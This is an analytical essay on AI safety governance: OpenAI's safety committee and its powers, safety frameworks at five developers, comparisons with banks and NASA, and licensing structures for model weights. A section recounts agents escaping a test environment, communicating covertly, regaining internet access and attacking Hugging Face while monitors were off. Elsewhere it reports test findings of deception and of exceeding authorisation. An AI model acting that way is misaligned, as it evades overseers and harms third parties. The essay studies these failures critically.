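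Overlap also has an advantage, because directors who attend the company's meetings know what it plans to launch and when. A fully separate board would depend on what managers chose to tell it. OpenAI could get most of this benefit by giving more nonprofit-only directors the observer rights that Kolter has.

The directors' outside interests also make it harder to regard the Foundation's board as an outside check. Most of the PBC's directors must be independent, but the PBC's board decides who counts as independent. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI added David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY to both boards in July 2026. Both men run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page by critics of the restructuring, adds that Bret Taylor, who chairs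 both boards, runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. None of this shows that a director has put another interest ahead of safety.

### Two formal delays

When O'Brien asked in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. In May 2026, he testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to a trial transcript cited by Not For Private Gain. He said that many other times the committee asked for information or more data before its final review, which delayed the release. He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

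This is the best public evidence that the committee does more than approve what it is given. The requests for data may matter more than the two formal delays. The committee seems to have used the tactic that Aghion and Tirole suggested for an uninformed board, which is to withhold approval until it sees evidence. It could do this without accusing anyone of building a dangerous model.

Kolter did not identify the models or say how long they waited. If a delay lasted a week and the company had spare time in its schedule, the lack of pushback is weak evidence of the committee's power. It would be strong evidence if the committee had held back a flagship model for three months while a competitor launched. Baker and colleagues' work on informal authority suggests that the most informative cases are those where a delay would seriously hurt the company, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether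 there has been one.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain assembled a chronology from OpenAI's own reports, an independent investigation and press coverage:

- From 12 May, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages on an improvised board. An OpenAI team noticed such exchanges as early as May but did not understand their significance.
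- On 27 June, staff who were responding to suspicious activity traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation. They advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required".
- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it, which also erased the message board, and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.
- The agents found another way to communicate and regained access to the internet. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted a weekend and involved more than 17,000 actions.
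- OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. It disclosed this on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

The agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI has automated monitors that scan a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it acknowledged that they had not been running on these evaluations. The Straits Times reported that two employees had already warned executives about poor monitoring.

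Staff had several warnings and at least two occasions to stop. It is not publicly known whether any of this reached the committee before the attack. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by early September, Сизов reported, and OpenAI did not answer a question about Kolter's view of its safety practices.

The remedy depends on whether the committee knew that agents had been escaping. If it knew and let the tests continue, OpenAI needs committee members with better judgement. If nobody told it, more capable members would have done no better, and OpenAI needs a rule that such incidents must be reported to the committee within hours.

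It is also unclear whether the committee could have stopped the tests. The models were not about to be released, and the only drastic measure the memorandum spells out is halting a release. The company could argue that the committee's power goes no further. The committee could reply that it oversees development as well as deployment, and that stopping a leaky evaluation is an obvious mitigation measure. The committee's reading seems to fit the text better, but the contract that would settle the question is secret.

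Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to consider only the mission, partly because of the attack. The attack is weak evidence of a breach, because the duty binds the PBC's directors and employees appear to have made the decisions of 27 June and 7 July. An engineer who keeps a test running to meet a deadline may be putting the schedule before the mission, but the duty applies only if the question reaches the board.

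California took a different legal route, suing both the Foundation and the PBC on 16 November under the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that it recently admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these claims. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, an OpenAI spokesman replied that the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. He also said the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

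### Staff and scope

The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had hired people to make grants but had not appointed a chief executive. At the Musk trial, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers, so the remark may mean less than the coalition thinks. Still, the description is odd, because the nonprofit's committee can veto the PBC's releases.

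The Foundation has the means to fix this. Under the memorandum, the PBC must give the nonprofit the staff, research and access to models it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. For example, the committee could ask for ten engineers to rerun the company's tests, and the PBC could refuse only if the Foundation's board agreed that the request was unreasonable. Nearly all of that board's members are also directors of the PBC. The memorandum gives the Foundation a right to ask for resources but doesn't require it to use that right, so the *OpenAI Report Card* goes too far in interpreting it as requiring the Foundation to staff the committee properly.

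Engineers borrowed from the PBC would also return to PBC managers afterwards, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism. Staff whom the Foundation hired and paid directly would be more independent, and it can easily afford them.

Another complaint is that OpenAI has not explained how it interprets "safety and security", the phrase that determines both when directors must ignore profit and when the committee's approval right applies. The phrase clearly covers a model that helps build weapons, but it is less clear whether it covers a decision to train a larger model, cut testing time or sell AI to the military. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish the relevant contract language and the 2024 written consent, which would resolve much of this uncertainty with almost no effort.

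OpenAI's own account is more favourable. The OpenAI Foundation says the committee "provides governance over safety and security practices across all of OpenAI" and credits the attorneys general with strengthening the framework. Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had. In 2025 Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter, particularly if the committee could hire staff. Ten months later Calvin signed the coalition's report, which found no sign that the committee had hired any.

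### The autumn of 2026

On 9 September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He is only a non-voting observer on the PBC's board, so he became the second nonprofit-only director, about seven weeks before the deadline. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and is a former Anthropic trustee. Yudkowsky had doubted that boards could recognise alignment expertise, but he took Christiano seriously.

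In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, and called these estimates subjective beliefs. He thought neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable, and he didn't present his appointment as an endorsement. California's complaint uses a line from the statement against OpenAI, attributing it to "current and former employees".

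Christiano can explain to his fellow directors why a test result is alarming, and he can recognise when a reassuring result means little. He has one vote on the committee and one of the eleven votes on the Foundation's board. If the others disagree with him, he can object, resign or speak publicly within the limits of confidentiality.

The committee's role in OpenAI's slowdown that autumn isn't known. In late September the company paused training of its most advanced models and then held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, attributed the decision to hold back Astra to concerns voiced by OpenAI's researchers and did not mention the committee. The committee may have insisted on the delay in private, or managers may have decided on it before the model reached its final review. If the managers decided, the episode reflects well on them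 but provides no evidence about the committee's veto.

OpenAI later wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. The PBC's charter bars directors from considering the cost to stockholders when deciding on such a pause. At the start of September, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra to customers, having rated it as having critical cyber capabilities. If the committee does have the last word on releases, it presumably approved that one within weeks of the Hugging Face disclosures, but it has not explained why.

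The PBC's first public report on its progress toward the mission could have covered all this. The memorandum requires one at least once a year, so the first was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had published none by September, and there is no public sign of one since.

OpenAI may also sell shares to the public. It filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026, according to ABC 10 News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). In July, Dina wrote that a listing was possible in 2027, and in mid-October Arroyo's *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business* (2026) still called it "potential".

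The Class N rights would survive a stock market listing unless the Foundation agreed to change them, which would require giving California 21 days' notice. But issuing new shares would reduce the Foundation's percentage of the stockholder vote. If it fell from 26 to 20 per cent, other stockholders could remove a director with about 83 per cent of their votes instead of 90. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the committee's contract would survive a listing. OpenAI would probably have to describe them to investors anyway, as Anthropic did with its trust, so a listing might show the public how far the committee's veto extends.

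## Safety officers inside the company and who may overrule them

By the time a model reaches OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the company's staff have chosen the tests, interpreted the results and built the safeguards. Developers' safety frameworks set out who makes these decisions and who approves a release. At OpenAI, the chief executive makes the final decision among managers. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive shared that decision with a safety officer. Under both arrangements, a safety officer cannot permanently block a release that the board wants.

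### From test results to a launch at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches Critical creates a new kind of threat. Models need adequate safeguards before release if they reach High, and also during development if they reach Critical.

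Suppose OpenAI staff have a new model that may be able to automate attacks on well-defended networks. They run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from across the company. SAG can ask for a closer investigation, such as having experts try to misuse the model, before judging whether the model has crossed the High threshold. If it has, staff write a second report that lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. SAG then recommends release, asks for more evidence or recommends stronger safeguards.

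The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", the chief executive or someone they designate. Leadership decides whether to launch and may accept the remaining risk. It also appoints SAG's members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who settles the group's position when necessary. Under the framework, SAG cannot "filibuster", so leadership can decide without SAG. A chief executive who expects an unwelcome recommendation could therefore act before SAG gives it, or replace the members when their terms end. The board can reverse the chief executive's decision.

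OpenAI did not name SAG's members in the framework, so outsiders can't tell how many understand alignment or how many answer to managers with launch dates to meet. A spokesperson said at the time that a staff member named Agarwal had led the group for two months, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

SAG probably has more influence than its formal position suggests. It approves the descriptions of how each severe harm could occur, and it decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. A chief executive who hasn't studied the results will often follow its advice, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. But under the framework, SAG's recommendations should be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which may discourage it from asking for a long delay.

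Employees can request a summary of the test results and of SAG's recommendation, except for highly sensitive information. This gives SAG some protection, because ignoring its advice hurts leadership's reputation only if people find out.

The staff who supply SAG with evidence may have less independence than before. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*). This structure lets one manager compare all the risks, but if the three leaders can reach the chief executive only through her, she decides which of their objections he hears.

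### Advice, delay and refusal

People use the word "veto" for three different powers. Someone with advisory power can make the decision-maker listen to an objection, but the decision-maker can reject it. Someone with the power to delay can stop a launch until a more senior person decides. Someone with the power of final refusal can stop a launch, and nobody inside the company can reverse that.

SAG's power is advisory, and a weak version of it, because leadership doesn't have to wait for the advice.

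OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a power to delay that the company gave to ordinary staff, for use when a model behaves dangerously during training or testing. Automated monitors examine what a model is doing and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If a model seems to have broken out of an important security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they "are expected to pause the activity".

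An escaped agent could therefore work for about an hour after the monitors detected it, whereas the attack on Hugging Face lasted a weekend. The rule also makes uncertainty a reason to stop an activity, which would have applied to the staff who let the cybersecurity evaluation continue on 27 June. OpenAI did not explain who can restart a paused activity, or what happens if a manager tells the teams to let it continue.

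At OpenAI, only the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) comes close to having the final power to refuse, since the company's managers and directors cannot lawfully overturn its decision. A policy alone can't easily give a safety officer the same power over the board.

### Five frameworks compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee whose main job is to make sure the company designs and follows the policy well. Under the May 2025 version, the officer approved decisions to train or release models, reviewed major contracts, received reports of violations and told the board about serious ones. The chief executive and the officer together decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough.

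If both of them had to agree, the officer could delay a launch by refusing. The launch would then wait until the officer gave way, the board intervened or the company appointed someone else. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in October 2024, was hard to push aside because he was also a co-founder and the chief science officer. Those roles also gave him a reason to want new models to succeed, which an officer with no other job would not have had.

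Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, staff draw up a response when a model approaches a dangerous capability, and internal councils such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve it. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* leaves the decision to senior managers without specifying their positions. In its *Risk Management Framework*, xAI planned to make particular employees the "owners" of particular risks but did not specify who approves a release.

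Developers rewrite these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Company and version | Who assesses | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse it | Who can amend the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Staff and SAG | SAG | Chief executive or designee | Board | Chief executive or designee, after SAG's recommendation |
| Anthropic, May 2025 (replaced February 2026) | Staff | Internal and outside experts comment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not stated | Board, after consulting the trust |
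| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Staff | Staff propose a response | Internal councils | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta, February 2025 | Staff, with outside experts | Not stated | Senior managers | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI, August 2025 | Staff | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

If a company's safety framework doesn't say who can reverse a decision, the board usually can. It is more serious if the framework doesn't say who makes the decision. A safety lead at xAI who objected to a launch could not learn from the company's 2025 framework whom to persuade, or who was accountable for ignoring the objection.

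None of the five gives a safety officer a final veto. Anthropic's officer and Google DeepMind's councils could delay a release by withholding approval, while OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could only advise.

### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 shows how little these documents reveal about a real case. Jain explained the decision in public, but under the Preparedness Framework it formally belonged to Sam Altman or someone he had designated, unless the SSC stepped in. Altman could have designated Jain. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, presents the delay as the company's own choice, made because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Public accounts don't identify who made the final decision.

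Whoever held the model back was probably more cautious than OpenAI's 2025 framework required. For a model with High capabilities, the framework requires OpenAI to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. OpenAI can argue that the model has good values, that it reliably follows instructions, that monitors would catch harmful actions, or that the model has too little access to cause severe harm. OpenAI's tests had found deception and a tendency to exceed what users had authorised, which would have weakened the first two arguments. But one good argument for each route to harm is enough, so OpenAI could have tried to justify a launch by pointing to its monitoring.

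By then OpenAI had added requirements outside the framework. In August it began asking for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. In November it described two safety reviews that a model must pass, one before it moves from research to use by employees and one before release to customers. It wrote that these decisions "may be reviewed" with SAG, so it is unclear whether SAG examines every model at every stage.

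### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

A safety officer's power depends on the rules the officer applies. Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, but version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

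Kaplan defended the change, telling Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. This is a serious argument, because a pause by one careful company could leave the most capable models in the hands of less careful ones. But companies are most tempted to cut corners when a rival is close behind, and a promise to pause that lapses in a close race does not protect against this.

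Under the earlier version of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The rewrite therefore needed the board's approval but not the trust's. The trust also had not yet chosen a majority of the directors.

If a safety lead had invoked the old pledge that winter and told the board that training had to stop, the directors could have stopped it, or they could have amended the policy and continued training without breaking any rule. A rule that the board can amend at one meeting can delay the board only until that meeting. But the company has to make the change in public, where employees, customers and journalists can object, and some boards would find that embarrassing enough to keep the promise.

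Developers need some way to amend their rules. Anthropic wrote its first policy about models that nobody had yet built, and a rule that nobody could change might force the company to keep running a useless test or ignore a new danger. A company could keep that flexibility and still protect its safety lead by, for example, delaying amendments for 90 days and never applying them to a model already under review. Anthropic could also require the trust's consent to any change that weakens the policy.

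### OpenAI's changing rules

OpenAI has also loosened its rules. Under its original framework of December 2023, it could release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could continue developing one only if that risk was "high" or lower, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*. The April 2025 version dropped these ratings and lets OpenAI release a model with High capability once leadership accepts that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

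The new version also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Experts disagreed about the update, and several praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

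Under the framework's strictest rule, if a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to add that standard to the framework before any model reached that threshold. On 7 August 2026, it concluded that GPT-6 Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. It paused much of the work on the model and let the rest continue under its strictest security controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the rating and described the safeguards the company would use, but the framework still contained no Critical standard.

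Not For Private Gain argued that OpenAI was improvising safeguards when it needed them instead of following a standard it had set beforehand. OpenAI could plausibly reply that it had specified its safeguards in public announcements, and that the rule doesn't say where it must specify them. The problem with such a vague rule is that OpenAI could continue by interpreting it, whereas Anthropic had to amend its policy to remove an obligation. OpenAI's chief executive had the final say on the interpretation unless the board intervened.

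In May 2026, OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
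| Main risks | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered if they substantially advance what AI agents can do | Covered in some cases, for the risk that a model evades oversight |
| Most dangerous capability level | Development halts until OpenAI specifies safeguards | No automatic halt to development |
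| Outside testing | OpenAI will arrange it if it thinks a model warrants it and good testers are available | OpenAI "may solicit" outside input |
| Changes to the rules | SAG recommends, leadership decides | Legal department oversees; final approver not stated |

Not For Private Gain called the newer document a "watered-down version" of the older one. This is only partly fair, because the newer framework covers smaller disasters and adds manipulation and loss of control to the main risks. But the coalition is right that it leaves out OpenAI's most demanding promise, which is to halt development. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer framework, so that promise is in the document that is harder to enforce. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

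The second framework gives safety staff no new authority. It refers readers to the same appendix, which gives the chief executive the decision, for details of how OpenAI decides on releases. SAG and the heads of safety and preparedness can propose changes, but so can executives, and the legal department decides which are necessary. OpenAI must present important changes to the SSC "for oversight", which could mean only that the committee is told about them.

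OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a rule. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, recorded only formatting changes to the web page of the newer Frontier Governance Framework in September (*OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework*, 2026). By mid-November, there was no public sign of a replacement for either existing framework.

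### What experts recommend

Specialists in AI governance broadly favour more formal risk management. Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 proposed practices, and 51 replied. Of those, 98 per cent agreed that developers should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit their models. The proposed practices also included appointing a chief risk officer and setting up a board risk committee.

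A later survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk and colleagues, 2024), asked 76 experts about 27 measures. They gave the highest ratings to incident reporting, and to outside audits and risk assessments done before release. These surveys record what experts consider sensible, and an expert who wants every developer to have a chief risk officer may still think the chief executive should be able to overrule that officer. To find out whether such officers reduce risk, researchers have to look at industries that have had them for longer.

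### Risk officers in banks

A bank's chief risk officer has a job much like a safety lead's. Traders and lenders earn money by taking risks, and the officer has to tell them when to stop. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Ellul and Yerramilli scored about 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score reflected whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether the officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also reflected how experienced the board's risk committee was and how often it met.

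Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better results during it. They also had lower "tail risk", meaning a smaller average share-price loss on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. From 1995 to 2010, banks with higher scores also tended to have lower tail risk the following year.

The study supports giving a safety lead high rank and pay as well as a title. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) similarly found that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did better in the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive.

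But these are correlations. A cautious board may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans, and its bank would then have been safer even with a weak officer. Researchers can control for a bank's size or type of business, but they can't fully measure how cautious its directors are. An AI company run by reckless people might therefore gain little from copying a careful bank's structure. Banks also suffer losses often enough for a board to check its risk officer's record, which is much harder to do at an AI company.

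### The loss of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Foam had struck its wing during launch. While Columbia was in orbit, NASA engineers tried three times to get images of the damage, but managers did not obtain any. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's organisation had contributed to the accident as much as the foam. The managers responsible for the schedule also controlled the money for safety work, and they in effect expected engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

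The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would set the technical requirements for the shuttle and alone could grant exceptions to them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently check whether the shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

At an AI company, a body like this would control the safety framework. A manager who wanted to launch a model that had failed a test would have to ask the body for an exception, and could not cut its budget or rewrite the test. This would address the weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements more directly than a better-paid safety officer would.

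NASA's administrator could still overrule the agency's experts. Before a shuttle flight in July 2006, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, declined to support a launch because they were still concerned about foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to fly anyway, reasoning that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station. Scolese and O'Connor accepted that the crew would have this refuge and did not take their objection further, and the shuttle returned safely.

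Their objection did not delay the launch, but they had put it on record, and Griffin had to defend his decision publicly. The safe return doesn't prove him right, because even a risky launch usually succeeds.

The shuttle's later record can't show whether the reforms worked. It flew 22 more missions without losing a crew, but at the pre-reform rate of two crews lost in 113 flights, it would still have had about two chances in three of doing so. The investigators based their recommendation on a detailed study of one organisation, and there was no similar agency without the reforms to compare it with.

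## Contracts that place the technology outside the board's control

NASA's administrator could launch a shuttle over his experts' objections because NASA owned the shuttle and employed the experts. An AI company that owns its model can overrule its safety staff in much the same way. On Yudkowsky's scale, a project reaches the "improving" level when a legal contract gives control of the technology to an alignment-aware research group rather than the board. No AI company is publicly known to have signed such a contract. The closest examples are terms in Google's purchase of DeepMind and in Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI.

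Yudkowsky called the research group a "silo", a closed part of a larger organisation. He wrote that a careful group inside a careless organisation leaves the whole project at the careless level. He made this point about secrecy but thought similar remarks applied to his other dimensions. This may be another reason he rated the contract inadequate, since the group would still depend on a company that didn't share its standards.

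### Why ownership matters

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart started from the fact that no contract covers everything. A licence signed in 2019 could not have listed what a company may do with AI agents that escape from their tests in 2026. Grossman and Hart used the term "residual right of control" for the power to decide whatever a contract leaves open, and they defined an asset's owner as whoever holds that power.

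When a contract doesn't mention a particular use of a model, the model's owner decides whether to allow it. If a company owns the model and has promised its safety group a veto only over public releases, the company can still use the model internally without the group's approval. If the group owns the model and has licensed the company only to run a public chatbot, the company needs the group's permission for any other use.

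Hart and John Moore added in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990) that the owner of an asset has influence over everyone who needs it for their work. Engineers who want to keep working on a model have a reason to please whoever can shut them out of it.

Ownership also affects who is willing to invest. Suppose the group could spend $40 million on a control method that raises a model's value from $100 million to $160 million, and that the two sides split equally whatever they gain by cooperating:

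- If the company owns the model, it can earn $100 million without the group. The two sides bargain over the extra $60 million, so the group gets $30 million and loses $10 million on the work.
- If the group owns the model, it could license it to another company for $20 million less than the model is worth here. It ends up with $150 million if it has developed the method and $90 million if it hasn't. The method is worth $60 million to the group, which therefore does the work.

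The company now has less reason to invest. If it could spend $40 million on a product that adds $60 million of value only in its own hands, it would have to share the gain with the group and would keep $30 million, which is $10 million less than it spent. Investors who pay for data centres will therefore resist giving the model to a small group, or ask for a way to get it back.

In these models, everyone will sell if offered enough money. But a group that believes a system could kill thousands of people may refuse any offer, in which case ownership works as a veto. A group that mainly wants money can use the same right to demand payment.

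### How the arrangement would work

Founders could set up the contract in five steps:

1. They form a separate entity, the holder, which might be a nonprofit so that nobody can buy it. Alignment researchers run its governing body, and the company can't appoint or dismiss them.
2. The company transfers its code, weights and confidential methods to the holder, along with everything its staff develop later.
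3. The holder licenses each model back to the company for specified uses, such as internal testing.
4. The company needs a written certificate from the holder before it puts a model to a new use or releases it.
5. If the company breaks a condition, the licence ends and the company must stop running the model.

If the company's board then votes unanimously to launch a model next month and the holder refuses the certificate, the board cannot lawfully launch the model. The board can fire its own safety lead, but it would still need the holder's certificate.

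The usual limits on binding a Delaware board are less of an obstacle to restrictive licences, because companies routinely sign them. In ruling against Moelis, Vice Chancellor Laster distinguished ordinary commercial contracts from agreements about how a company governs itself. A court might still scrutinise a licence whose real purpose was to take safety decisions away from the directors.

### Where the arrangement can fail

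*Ownership of new work.* Under American copyright law, an employer counts as the author of code its employees write for their jobs, unless both sides agree otherwise in a signed document. Inventors initially own their inventions, but employment contracts nearly always transfer them to the employer. Without a further agreement, the company would therefore own each new model, and the holder would have only the old ones.

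The wording of that paperwork can decide who owns the technology. A Stanford researcher had agreed to assign his future inventions to the university, then signed a form at a biotech company that began "do hereby assign". In *Stanford v. Roche*, a federal appeals court ruled in 2009 that the company's form had transferred the rights immediately, while Stanford's was only a promise. The Supreme Court upheld the result in 2011. A holder that gets only a promise of future models could similarly lose them to a party whose contract transfers the rights immediately.

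Copyright also may not protect weights at all, since an automated process produces them. If it doesn't, the holder would have to rely on its contracts and on trade secret law, which stops protecting information once it becomes public.

The two parties to a contract can normally change it. The company might offer the holder $2 billion for alignment research in return for dropping the certificate for internal use, and the researchers might sincerely think this a good bargain. The contract could also require an outside body's consent to any change. It should state that the parties can't remove this requirement on their own, because general American contract principles otherwise often let them change an outsider's rights until the outsider has accepted or relied on them.

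A holder without its own computing power can refuse a launch, but it can't run its own tests or finish training a model. If the company also pays the researchers, it can cut off their salaries.

The company could also train a replacement. Its engineers remember how they built the first model, and Yudkowsky guessed that someone who learned a careful project's key ideas could build an unaligned AGI with a tenth of the labour. The licence can cover every later model the company makes, but it doesn't bind a new company that hires the same engineers, and California doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

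If the company launches without a certificate, a court may award money instead of ordering it to stop. The wording of the licence can improve the holder's chances of getting an order. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a federal appeals court held that World of Warcraft players who used a program to play for them had broken their contract but had not infringed copyright, because the licence's ban on such programs was only a promise. If a licence instead makes the certificate a condition of copying the software, a launch without one can be infringement, which gives the holder a stronger case for an injunction. The parties can also state in the licence that a breach would cause irreparable harm, and Delaware courts usually give weight to such statements.

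Separate ownership works best when the company becomes insolvent or is sold. If a company that owns its weights goes bankrupt, the court can sell them. If the company only has a non-exclusive licence, its creditors generally can't transfer the licence without the owner's consent. The owner has to avoid bankruptcy too, because its own creditors could then sell the weights, and section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code would let the company keep using the technology under the existing licence. The company also keeps its licence if someone buys its shares, so the owner would want a clause that ends the licence when control of the company changes.

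### DeepMind and Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014. The two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the purchase, according to a 2019 article in *1843* magazine that 9to5Google summarised. The agreement was meant to stop Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. It would also give an Ethics Board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created, "whenever it may be created".

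If this account is right, the agreement came closer to the "improving" level than anything else a major developer has accepted, because it covered the technology itself and put someone other than the parent company in charge. But the account of how the companies signed it comes from one anonymous person familiar with the deal. Neither the agreement nor the membership of the Ethics Board is public, so outsiders can't check whether the members understood alignment, who could replace them, or how the agreement defined AGI.

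Enforcement looks like the weakest part of the agreement. DeepMind and Google signed it as separate companies, but after the sale Google owned DeepMind and could choose its directors. Unless the founders or the Ethics Board had their own right to enforce the agreement, the only party that could sue Google was a company Google controlled. The two companies could presumably also have amended the agreement whenever Google wanted.

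The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years negotiating with Google for legal independence, including a structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought a single company should not control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. In November 2017, while DeepMind was still seeking independence, Yudkowsky guessed that it might be possible "to save the Earth" if DeepMind formed a secure, closed group with the right understanding of alignment and allowed that group trustworthy command.

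DeepMind had little to bargain with, because if it left Google it would have to find money elsewhere. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) describes the sale to Google as having given DeepMind "a parent company that prints cash", which OpenAI and Anthropic still lack.

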